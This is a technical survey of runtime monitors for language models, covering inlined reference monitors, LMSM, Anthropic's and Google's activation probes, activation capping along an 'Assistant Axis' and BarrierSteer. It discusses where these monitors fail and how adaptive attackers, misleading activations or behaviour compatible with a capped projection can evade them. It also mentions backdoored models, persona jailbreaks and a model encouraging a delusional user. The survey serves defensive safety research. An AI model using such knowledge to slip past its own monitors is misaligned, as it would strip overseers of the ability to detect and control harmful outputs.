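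Putting checks inside the program they watch is an old idea. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) describes a tool that inserts a copy of a security automaton before every instruction of a program, then removes the parts of each copy that cannot matter at that point. For example, under the rule against sending messages after reading a file, an instruction that adds two numbers needs no check.

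This is called an inlined reference monitor. It avoids the overhead of switching to a separate monitor, and it can observe events that never pass through the operating system. But the monitor shares memory with a program that may be malicious, so Erlingsson and Schneider had to prevent the program from changing the automaton's variables, jumping past the checks, or altering its own code. With only these basic memory protections, three test programs for Intel processors took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long to run.

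Schneider, Morrisett and Harper recall in *A Language-Based Approach to Security* that a monitor able to check every machine instruction had seemed very powerful but was hard to use in practice, because machine code does not mark the things that policies are about. Even a function call has to be recognised from a typical pattern of instructions, and writing policies this way was awkward and error-prone. A monitor that can read every activation in a neural network has a similar problem, made harder by the lack of any documentation of which patterns correspond to the things a policy is about.

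Complete mediation is difficult for inlined monitors too. Vanoverberghe and Piessens (2008), in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, added checks around calls to sensitive functions in programs for Microsoft's .NET platform. Which function a call runs can depend on data that exists only at run time, so an attacker can disguise a sensitive call as an ordinary one. Vanoverberghe and Piessens designed a method that handles such cases and proved complete mediation for a simplified model of the .NET language.

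LMSM also inlines part of its monitor by inserting the copying operation into the compiled model. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that the operation always runs. Instead, LMSM checks on every request that it did, which also catches failures from causes nobody anticipated. An inlined monitor with a proof is stronger where the proof applies, but a proof about a simplified model may not cover everything the real system does.

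### LMSM and the three classical requirements

A reference monitor has to be always invoked, tamperproof and small enough to verify.

LMSM comes closest to being always invoked. In a supported configuration, every request either goes through the checks the policy lists or ends in an outcome the operator can see. But the policy may require very little checking, such as evaluating only token 64. LMSM also protects only the server it runs on, so an operator who offers the same model through an unprotected server has the same problem Optus had with its old interface.

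LMSM does not work with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a faster method drafts several tokens for the model to check, or with the usual methods for splitting a model across several GPUs. The largest models need several GPUs, so LMSM would have to be extended before it could protect them.

LMSM is harder to tamper with than the inlined monitors of 1999. The engine multiplies and adds a language model's weights in a fixed order, so neither the weights nor a prompt can jump past a check or overwrite the monitor's variables. A user can still choose words that produce misleading activations, which give the monitor wrong evidence without altering it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest combining several backends, but nobody yet knows whether that makes the attacks harder.

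LMSM also assumes that the operator, everything the operator installs, and the model can be trusted. This excludes models with deliberate backdoors, like the one Ball and colleagues construct. Such a backdoor would be a modern version of the "trap door" that Anderson worried about in 1972, which a programmer hides in an application and a partner later opens by typing a particular string. Trusting the model is riskier when the operator downloads it from strangers.

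LMSM falls furthest short of the requirement to be small. Its release gate is simple and contains no thresholds or detection rules, but it depends on vLLM, on the software that compiles the model and on the model itself. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper faced a related problem with tools that remove unnecessary checks from a program, because a bug in such a tool could remove a necessary check. They proposed that the tool also produce a certificate that a much smaller program can verify, so that only the smaller program needs to be trusted. LMSM's record of each request serves a similar purpose for the engine's shortcuts, but it only counts activations and evaluations and does not verify their values.

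Zhang and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware, which is designed to resist tampering even by the machine's owner, could run the gate and store its records. A provider could then prove to users which policy an answer had passed. The evidence would still come from an engine and a model outside that hardware.

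## Probes in production at Anthropic and Google

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described activation probes for a commercial language model. Such probes screen so much ordinary traffic that even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. Neither paper uses the theory of enforceable policies, but some engineering choices, such as whether to average a probe's scores or take the highest one, determine which rule the monitor enforces and whether that rule is a safety property.

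### Labels for whole exchanges, scores for every token

Anthropic's classifiers are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, used separate language models to check prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that this version increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of production queries. The researchers first replaced it with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with its prompt. This caught more attacks but used about 50% more compute, so they turned to linear probes, which reuse activations the model has already computed.

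Each exchange in the training data has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe must score every token because the service streams its answers. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 200 harmless tokens, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would give every token its exchange's label, so the shared tokens would be labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. This would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on those tokens.

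Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. First, they average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, where a score of 0 means a 50% probability of harm. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen around it score −1, the average is about −0.4, so the odd token does not cause an alarm. Second, they give each position *t* a weight in training that depends on its averaged score *z*:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / (the sum of exp(*z*) over all positions)

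If an exchange had three positions with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last would get 98.7% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore gets almost no weight. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is weighted heavily, which is appropriate because a single alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

In production, a moving average replaces the 16-token window. Each new average is a weighted sum of the latest score and the previous average, so the server has to store only one number. The probe was not trained with the moving average, so the rule the system enforces differs slightly from the one the probe learned.

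The probe reads every layer. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. The probe adds very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, an all-layer probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

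### Anthropic's two-stage cascade

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange, and if the score passes a threshold, the system runs a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, if the system blocked answers with a final score above 0, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 would give −0.15, and the answer would continue.

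The probe and the text classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. But the classifier can correct only the probe's false positives, since it never receives an exchange that the probe scores below the first threshold.

During December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on production traffic as a shadow deployment, which normally means recording what a system would do without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with three other designs:

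| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade of two text classifiers. Anthropic's announcement puts the added compute at roughly 1%. The two systems just above it in the table refused slightly less often, so the probe did not reduce refusals.

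The vulnerability figures come from tests in which Anthropic invited people to break each system. They looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is a strategy that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against the final system, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no strategy that worked on all eight questions.

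One discovery is too few to estimate a precise rate. At the rate for separate prompt and answer classifiers, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities, and if discoveries were independent, one or none would be found by chance about 12% of the time. Anderson's doubts about break-in tests also apply. Bounty participants didn't find a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the cascade of two text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

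### Long prompts at Google

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that monitor prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not its answers, for requests to help with cyberattacks. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so a user can paste in several code repositories along with a short request. Training on prompts of that length cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

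The usual designs failed this test. A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. To see why, suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 400 tokens, but almost −1 in a prompt of 900,000.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still missed 88%. Even if each harmful token had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 200 harmful tokens would have only 18% of the total weight in the longer prompt.

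Their alternative, MultiMax, drops the weighted average. It has several heads, each of which scores every token and keeps only its highest score, and the probe adds up the results:

*f* = the sum over heads *h* of maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)

Here *y*ⱼ is the activation at token *j* after a small network has processed it, and *v*ₕ is a vector that head *h* has learned. Extra harmless tokens cannot lower the result. For most of their further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a related design that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The table shows how some of the probes did on long prompts after training only on short ones, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, given written instructions, for comparison:

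| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest ten-token average (the chosen probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads, trained with the maximum | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Taking the maximum score over all tokens can also cause many false alarms, because one mistaken token is enough to trigger one. Suppose each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an alarm, independently of the others. The chance of a false alarm would then be 0.04% for a prompt of 400 tokens and 59% for a prompt of 900,000. Averaging scores over ten tokens before taking the maximum removes some isolated spikes.

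Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. It allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Unlike Anthropic's probe, this one can therefore flag a prompt on its own. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. Their error measure gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, so an operator with other priorities might prefer a different method.

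Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini, but the figures come from test sets, not live traffic. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. On a set of disguised attacks written by a language model, the chosen probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

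### When an alarm can be withdrawn

Suppose a probe scores the four tokens of an answer 0, 4, 0 and 0, and a value above 1 triggers an alarm. The table shows three ways of combining the scores. The moving average here is half the new score plus half the previous average.

| After token | Score | Maximum so far | Mean so far | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
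| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

The maximum never falls, so once it exceeds the threshold, no later token can bring it back down. "The maximum must not exceed 1" is therefore a safety property, and a monitor that stops the answer at token 2 gives the same verdict as one that waits for the end.

The mean also rises above the threshold of 1 at token 2, but it ends at exactly 1, which is allowed. The rule "the mean of the finished answer must not exceed 1" therefore breaks Schneider's condition that a rejected beginning stays rejected. A monitor that can only stop the answer cannot enforce this rule exactly. If it stops at the first crossing, it enforces a stricter rule, that the mean must never exceed 1, and blocks this answer even though the finished version would have been allowed. To enforce the original rule, the service would have to hold back the whole answer until it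 is finished.

The moving average in Anthropic's probe can fall in the same way. But a single alarm blocks everything that follows, so the system in effect enforces a limit on the highest value the average reaches. A limit on any running score becomes a safety property if the first crossing is final.

Developers who choose a threshold by testing a probe on the final mean of each answer will underestimate the number of false alarms. For the scores 0, 4, 0 and 0, they will record no alarm, but the live system will stop at token 2. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this error by counting an alarm at any point in the answer. They warn, though, that their figures may understate how many attacks succeed, because they counted an attack as blocked even if the alarm came late, when a streaming service might already have sent harmful text.

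Google's probes avoid this problem because the whole prompt is available before the model writes anything. The system can compute either a mean or a maximum over the prompt before it allows or refuses the request, so rules based on either are equally enforceable, and the choice between them affects only the probe's accuracy.

### What a 0.05% flag rate means

If Anthropic's system flags 0.05% of queries, it flags 500 in every million. How many of those are harmful depends on how common harmful queries are, which Cunningham and colleagues do not report. Suppose 100 queries in a million are harmful and the system catches 90 of them. The other 410 flags are then mistakes, and the system's precision, the share of flagged queries that are harmful, is only 18%.

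The calculation also depends on what the 0.05% refers to. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused, while Anthropic's announcement describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. With the second definition, the system would flag about 500 harmless queries as well as the 90 harmful ones. The table assumes throughout that the system catches 90% of harmful queries:

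| Harmful queries per million | Harmful queries caught | Precision if 0.05% of all queries are flagged | Precision if 0.05% of harmless queries are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 90 | 18% | 15% |
| 500 | 450 | 90% | 47% |

When harmful queries are very rare, nearly all flags are mistakes under either definition. That may still be acceptable, because only about 1 user query in 2,000 gets an unnecessary refusal. But a flag would be a poor reason to ban a user or report them to the police unless someone reviewed the case first.

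A low flag rate does not show that the system catches most of the harm. If 1,000 queries in a million were harmful and the system flagged 500 in total, it would miss at least half of the harmful ones. The second stage is valuable because the probe alone would have low precision if harmful queries were rare. The probe escalates about 55,000 queries in a million, so if 100 of those million were harmful, fewer than 0.2% of the escalated queries would be harmful.

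### Later changes at Anthropic

By July 2026, Anthropic was using the same design against cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that month, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a language model that then decides together with the probe. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks by AI agents, because these can enable widespread abuse.

Anthropic has also changed how its system responds to an alarm. The Hacker News (2026) reported that when a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a more capable model from June, the system sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Ligatti and colleagues would call this an edit, because the monitor suppresses one answer and supplies another. A false alarm then leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes a stricter threshold easier to justify.

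Anthropic made its rule stricter by adding a "safety margin", which it describes in a post on Fable 5's safeguards. The classifiers deliberately block some harmless or low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin works like the lower probe threshold discussed earlier and has the same limit, because nobody can show that it catches every dangerous request.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the older model, so up to 5% may have involved one. Comparing this with the earlier flag rate of 0.05% per query does not show how much stricter the system became, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. At the earlier rate, about 2.5% of 50-query sessions would contain a flag if the flags were independent.

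In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic still chose a wide margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and the model's safeguards trigger more readily than those of Opus 5.

### How much the model's own computation adds

Anthropic argues that probes can detect signs of harm that a text classifier misses. This might be because the activations contain information from the computation that produced the answer, or because a large model is good at understanding text. If the second explanation is right, a monitor could work as well by having the model process the conversation again later.

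In October 2026, Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* In their main task, a user hints at an answer, then a model reads an anecdote from an online forum and judges whether the person who wrote it was in the wrong. The monitor has to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers also ran the model without the hint, so they know the correct label. In a second task, an agent reviews a proposed code change, and the monitor has to detect whether an injected instruction caused the agent to accept the change.

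The monitor is a small set of extra weights that switch on only after the exchange has ended, so it can use the model's stored computation without having influenced it. Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original computation and others on the same model's computation as it processed an altered copy of the exchange. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models on the main task. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

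| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original computation | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same words, packed into one message | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same exchange, after a note saying it is a replay | 0.95–0.97 |
| A reworded exchange | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the model's relative confidence in its two possible answers | 0.92–0.96 |

Access to the original computation helped, but its advantage over the best altered copy was at most 0.014. The advantage was often larger when rewording the anecdote changed the model's behavior, which is also when a reread copy is least reliable. A separate check showed that the monitors could use information that was not in the text. They could tell whether the researchers had added or subtracted a random vector in the model's activations.

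These tasks allow only two answers and no written reasoning, and the monitors are more flexible than linear probes, so the result may not carry over to Anthropic's or Google's systems. Still, it suggests that much of a production probe's appeal is that it needs little extra computation. A monitor that has the model reread every conversation might be nearly as accurate, but it would need another forward pass, while a probe uses activations that the server has already computed.

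### Detectors and reference monitors

Both companies' probes can fairly be called statistical detectors. A probe is right at a rate measured on a particular collection of prompts, whereas a kernel looking up Alice's permission gets the entry right every time. The person who writes the prompt also influences the activations the probe scores. Given what Kramár and colleagues concede about adaptive attacks, neither system comes close to what Anderson meant by a certified monitor. The papers also don't show that every score reaches the component that blocks the answer, which is the problem LMSM was built to solve.

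But ordinary reference monitors also depend on evidence that can be wrong. If a thief logs in with Alice's password, the kernel enforces her permissions correctly but gives the thief her access. People still find the check worthwhile. A probe's score is weaker evidence than a password, because an attacker doesn't need one particular secret and can keep trying prompts until one scores low enough.

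Exact enforcement has some value even when the evidence is weak. After an alarm, neither the user nor the model can restart the answer. If harmful text still gets through and the operator has confirmed that every check ran, the developers know that the fault must lie in the scores or the threshold.

How much protection this gives depends on the type of harm. Scams do damage that adds up over many attempts, so blocking half of the attempts prevents perhaps half the damage. With weapons, one success could be catastrophic, but an attacker may need many correct answers to succeed. If an attacker needed eight answers, and each had an independent 30% chance of getting past the monitor, all eight would get through less than 0.01% of the time.

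A strategy that works on every question removes this protection, because the eight chances are no longer independent. Anthropic therefore focuses its tests on finding such strategies. They are a good reason not to rely on the probe alone, and Anthropic also uses access controls, safety training and later review of conversations.

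## Activation capping: holding one direction above a threshold

Activation capping changes activations, whereas Anthropic's and Google's probes only read them. At certain layers, the server measures how far each activation points in a chosen direction, raises any value below a threshold to that threshold, and lets the model continue writing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) proposed the method to keep chat models in their usual character. The cap enforces the threshold almost perfectly, but the model still gives a fair number of harmful answers.

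### Deriving the Assistant Axis

Models learn from their training text to write as many different characters. Developers then train them to write mostly as a helpful AI assistant, but users can still ask for other characters. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, exploit this by telling the model to play a character, such as a hacker or an extremist, who would answer a request that the assistant would refuse.

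Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates a model's default character from the characters it plays. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed the same steps for each:

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Claude also wrote five prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
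2. The model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also gave 1,200 answers as itself, with either no instruction or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".
3. A second language model picked out the answers that stayed fully in character.
4. For each role, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of those answers. They did the same for the default answers.
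5. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the default vector. The result is the Assistant Axis, and each layer has its own.

Moving activations along this axis changes how the model behaves. When the researchers prompted Qwen to act as an economist, it replied that it was a language model, but when they also pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it replied that it came from São Paulo. Pushing activations towards the Assistant end made the models give fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks.

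Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. In simulated chats, coding requests kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional conversations and discussions of the model's nature moved them away from it. In one of these chats, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were awakening an AI, even after the user said relatives were worried. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen gave more cautious answers.

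### The update rule

Let *v* be a vector of length 1 that points along the axis towards the Assistant end. The projection of an activation *h* onto *v*, written ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how far *h* points towards the Assistant end. With a threshold *t*, capping replaces each activation like this:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *t*, 0)

If the projection is already *t* or more, the minimum is 0 and *h* stays the same. Otherwise, the rule adds just enough of *v* to raise the projection to *t*.

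Suppose the activation is *h* = (2, 0) and the direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2. If the threshold is 2, the shortfall is 0.8, so the rule adds 0.8*v*, which is (0.48, 0.64). The new activation is (2.48, 0.64), and its projection is 2.48 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.8 = 2. This edit does not change the part of the activation at right angles to *v*, and no smaller edit would have reached the threshold.

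*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this version of the operation a floor, which is a clearer name because the threshold is a minimum. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, whatever its projection:

| Projection before | After adding 0.8 to everything | After capping at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
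| 3 | 3.8 | 3 |

The fixed addition leaves the first activation below 2 and moves the third one unnecessarily.

### Exact enforcement without stopping

The cap enforces the rule "the projection at this layer is at least *t*". This is a safety property, because one low projection breaks the rule and nothing later can undo the violation. A monitor that can only stop the model could enforce the rule by ending the answer at the first low projection, but the model would then be almost useless. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, ran the published cap on Qwen and on several versions they had retrained. On average, 32 to 43% of the activations at the capped layers had projections below the threshold while the models were writing, so such a monitor would probably end most answers within a few tokens.

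Capping edits activations whose projection is below the threshold *t* and lets the answer continue, much as an edit automaton replaces a forbidden action. It is sound for its rule because adding (*t* − *p*)*v* to an activation with projection *p* always gives a projection of exactly *t*. Every activation that leaves a capped layer therefore has a projection of at least *t*, whatever the prompt. Capping is also transparent for that rule because it doesn't change compliant activations. Neither property depends on a classifier being right.

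The arithmetic works only if *v* has length 1, so the operator has to rescale the raw axis first. Rounding can also leave projections slightly below the threshold. Kumar and colleagues ran the models with 16-bit numbers and found shortfalls of up to 0.39, compared with thresholds of 21 to 64.5 for Qwen's capped layers. The edit has to run on every forward pass, so a cap needs the same protection against skipped operations that LMSM gives its monitors.

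### Why one layer is not enough

Activation capping guarantees the threshold only at the output of the capped layer, because the next layer adds its own output and can push the projection back below the threshold. For example, if the cap raises a projection from 1.2 to the threshold of 2 and the next layer adds a vector whose projection is −1.5, the total falls to 0.5, assuming the axis points the same way in both layers.

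This probably explains why Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and of 8, 16 and 24 in Llama. The best compromise between safety and ability was capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71), with a separate axis and threshold for each layer. If the numbering starts at 0, ten layers in Qwen and eight in Llama come after the last cap and can lower the projection again.

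A model can also recover from an edit while answering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards irrelevant concepts while it answered simple questions. In one case, they asked how to calculate probabilities and steered the model towards body positions. It started with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and went back to probability while the steering was still on. The model recovered in 3.8% of answers, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%.

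Similar resistance could weaken a helpful edit. But much of the recovery McKenzie and colleagues observed seems to depend on the model reading its own off-topic text, since the model also corrected itself when they gave it an off-topic opening without steering it. A cap that keeps a model sounding like an assistant doesn't produce such an obvious mistake, so it may not trigger the same response.

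### Calibration and results

To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default character and some from others. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving ability. The 25th percentile is also roughly the average projection for default responses.

The percentile apparently counts from the Assistant end. The axis is the difference between default and role-played answers, so default answers project higher on average, and a threshold near their average has to be high in the overall distribution. A threshold there makes the cap quite strict, because many tokens in ordinary answers will fall below it, which fits the 32 to 43% that Kumar and colleagues measured. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, nevertheless describes capping as a light-touch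 method that acts only when activations leave their normal range.

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks covering 44 kinds of harm. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's own summary). To check whether the cap reduced the models' abilities, they used 541 instruction-following problems (IFEval), 1,400 general knowledge problems (MMLU Pro), 1,000 school math problems (GSM8k) and 171 emotional intelligence problems (EQ-Bench). The best settings for Qwen and Llama caused no meaningful loss, and some settings slightly improved the scores. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the cap works.

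Without a cap, the jailbreaks worked 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% reduction would still leave success rates of about 26 to 35%. All the remaining harmful answers satisfied the rule at every capped layer, apart from rounding.

### How closely the projection tracks behaviour

A separate experiment shows why the rule allows so many harmful answers. Lu and colleagues started 2,750 conversations by assigning the model a role and asking a harmless question. They recorded the projection of its reply, then continued each conversation with 440 different harmful questions, one at a time. The model tended to give harmful answers more often after replies further from the Assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these figures suggests that the projection accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in that frequency.

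For example, the angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the default character, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A cap based on distance would edit the activations about as much for a user who wants a harmless story told by an angel as for one who wants a demon's advice.

A high projection was more informative, since replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. But the model had produced those projections by itself, and raising a projection artificially does not recreate everything else that normally comes with it. Even the Assistant end has some unwanted associations. When Lu and colleagues told a model to play a human trafficker and steered it towards that end, it still suggested where to find targets, but now in the bland tone of a recruitment guide.

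Kumar and colleagues give an example of unwanted behaviour that persists under the cap. They retrained copies of Qwen on invented documents about people who use AI assistants. In one set of documents, users mostly wanted to exploit others, and in another they mostly wanted to help. The models then played a game in which they could send part of $10 to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it.

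| Training documents | Average sent, no cap | Average sent, with cap |
|---|---|---|
| Users want to help others | $5.78 | $5.55 |
| Users want to exploit others | $4.01 | $3.29 |

The cap slightly widened the gap between the two models. The belief that users mostly exploit others also persisted in the second model. That model had drifted further from the Assistant end than any other retrained model, so the cap had plenty of drift to correct, but the belief evidently did not depend on that drift.

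### Languages other than English

Lu and colleagues derived both the axis and the threshold from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the derivation for Qwen in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

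Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Sampling noise cannot explain most of these differences, because two separate derivations of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969, and two of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one, although Chinese was an exception at 0.621.

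Given these similarities, adding 0.8 along the English axis moves an activation by 0.8 × 0.911, or 0.73, along the Spanish axis, but by only 0.30 along the Swahili one. Most of the edit to a Swahili conversation would therefore go in directions unrelated to the Swahili assistant. Yoo and colleagues measured these similarities at layer 32, and the differences between languages shrink somewhat in later layers, where the cap applies.

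They also compared each language's average default activation with the English thresholds at layers 46 to 53. English was above the thresholds and the other 30 languages were below them. Languages with the least text on the web were generally furthest below. Capping would therefore edit the model's activations when a Swahili speaker asks for a recipe, even without a jailbreak or role-play.

This is a failure of transparency with respect to the intended policy, which is that the model acts in its default character. A Qwen model that answers a Swahili question normally already satisfies that policy, so a transparent cap would leave the conversation unchanged. The cap is transparent for the literal rule that stands in for the policy, since an activation below the threshold does violate that rule.

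The failure matters less if the edits don't change what the answers mean. The looser standard of effective enforcement allows such edits, and in English the models did well on the four ability tests despite frequent edits. Yoo and colleagues measured projections but did not run the cap in other languages, so nobody knows whether ordinary answers in Swahili would get worse.

The English axis still offers some protection in other languages. In nine of them, steering Qwen strongly towards the Assistant end reduced useful help with harmful requests from 51.1% to 22.9% of answers, and at that strength the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. An operator could keep the English axis and set a separate threshold for each language, but the server would have to identify the language correctly, and a conversation that mixed several would have no obvious threshold.

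### What an operator can rely on

An attacker who keeps trying may eventually get past a probe, but no input can push a capped layer's projection below the threshold, so any jailbreak that depends on a low projection stops working. Capping takes very little computation, and the user still gets an answer.

The attacker can instead look for harmful behaviour that is compatible with a projection of *t*. There are many possibilities to search, because the threshold constrains only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. On ordinary chats, all the directions that distinguish characters together accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single straight direction fully captures the assistant's character. A more complicated boundary might fit better, such as the curved one that the BarrierSteer system learns from examples.

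Capping can also hide drift. Lu and colleagues suggest detecting drift by monitoring the projection during conversations, but a monitor that reads the projection just after a cap will never find a value below *t*, however far the model would otherwise have drifted. An operator who wants to cap and still detect drift can record how much the cap added, which was 0.8 in the two-entry example.

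## BarrierSteer: steering activations into a learned safe region

An activation cap keeps activations on one side of a flat boundary, but the activations for many harmful answers also lie on the permitted side. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a curved boundary from examples of harmful and harmless answers, then corrects activations that cross it. The correction method comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as robots within set limits. The paper also proves a guarantee, but its conditions are much harder to meet in a language model than in a robot.

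### Control barrier functions

Suppose a computer sets the speed of a robot driving towards a wall. Let *b* be the distance to the wall in metres, so the robot is in the safe region as long as *b* is not negative. In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that, under mild conditions, a system stays in such a region exactly when it never moves outwards at the boundary. But a controller that acts only at the boundary would have to stop the robot instantly.

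A control barrier function spreads the limit over the whole region. It is a smooth function *b* that is zero or more inside the region and negative outside it, and the controller must always be able to satisfy this condition:

d*b*/d*t* ≥ −α*b*

Here α is a positive number. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres from the wall, at up to 0.5 when it is 1 metre away, and not at all when it reaches the wall. The distance then stays at or above *b*(0)·e^(−α*t*), which never falls below zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains why this condition makes the safe region forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. If a disturbance pushes the system out, *b* becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, which brings the system back towards the region.

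"Never let *b* fall below zero" is a safety property, and forward invariance means that every run starting inside the region satisfies it. A monitor that can only stop the robot could enforce this property if the robot stopped instantly, but a barrier controller lets the robot keep working. At each moment, the controller chooses the command closest to the planned one that still satisfies the condition. It finds this command by solving a quadratic program, minimising the squared distance between the two commands under linear constraints.

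The controller enforces a slightly stricter rule than "do not hit the wall". It also slows down a robot that might have avoided a collision by braking hard at the last moment.

### Learning the barrier from labelled answers

Tran and colleagues learn *b* from examples because the harmfulness of text can't be measured directly, as the distance to a wall can. They used 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench for training and kept 80 others for testing. They turned the behaviours into prompts using nine kinds of attack, collected the model's answers, and used HarmBench's classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe.

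They then recorded the activation at layer 20 for every token of every answer and gave each one the label of the whole answer. This produced about 2.75 million labelled activations per model, which they used to train four small neural networks that each turn an activation into a single number. Training penalises any negative number on a safe example, and penalises an unsafe example unless at least one of the four numbers is clearly negative.

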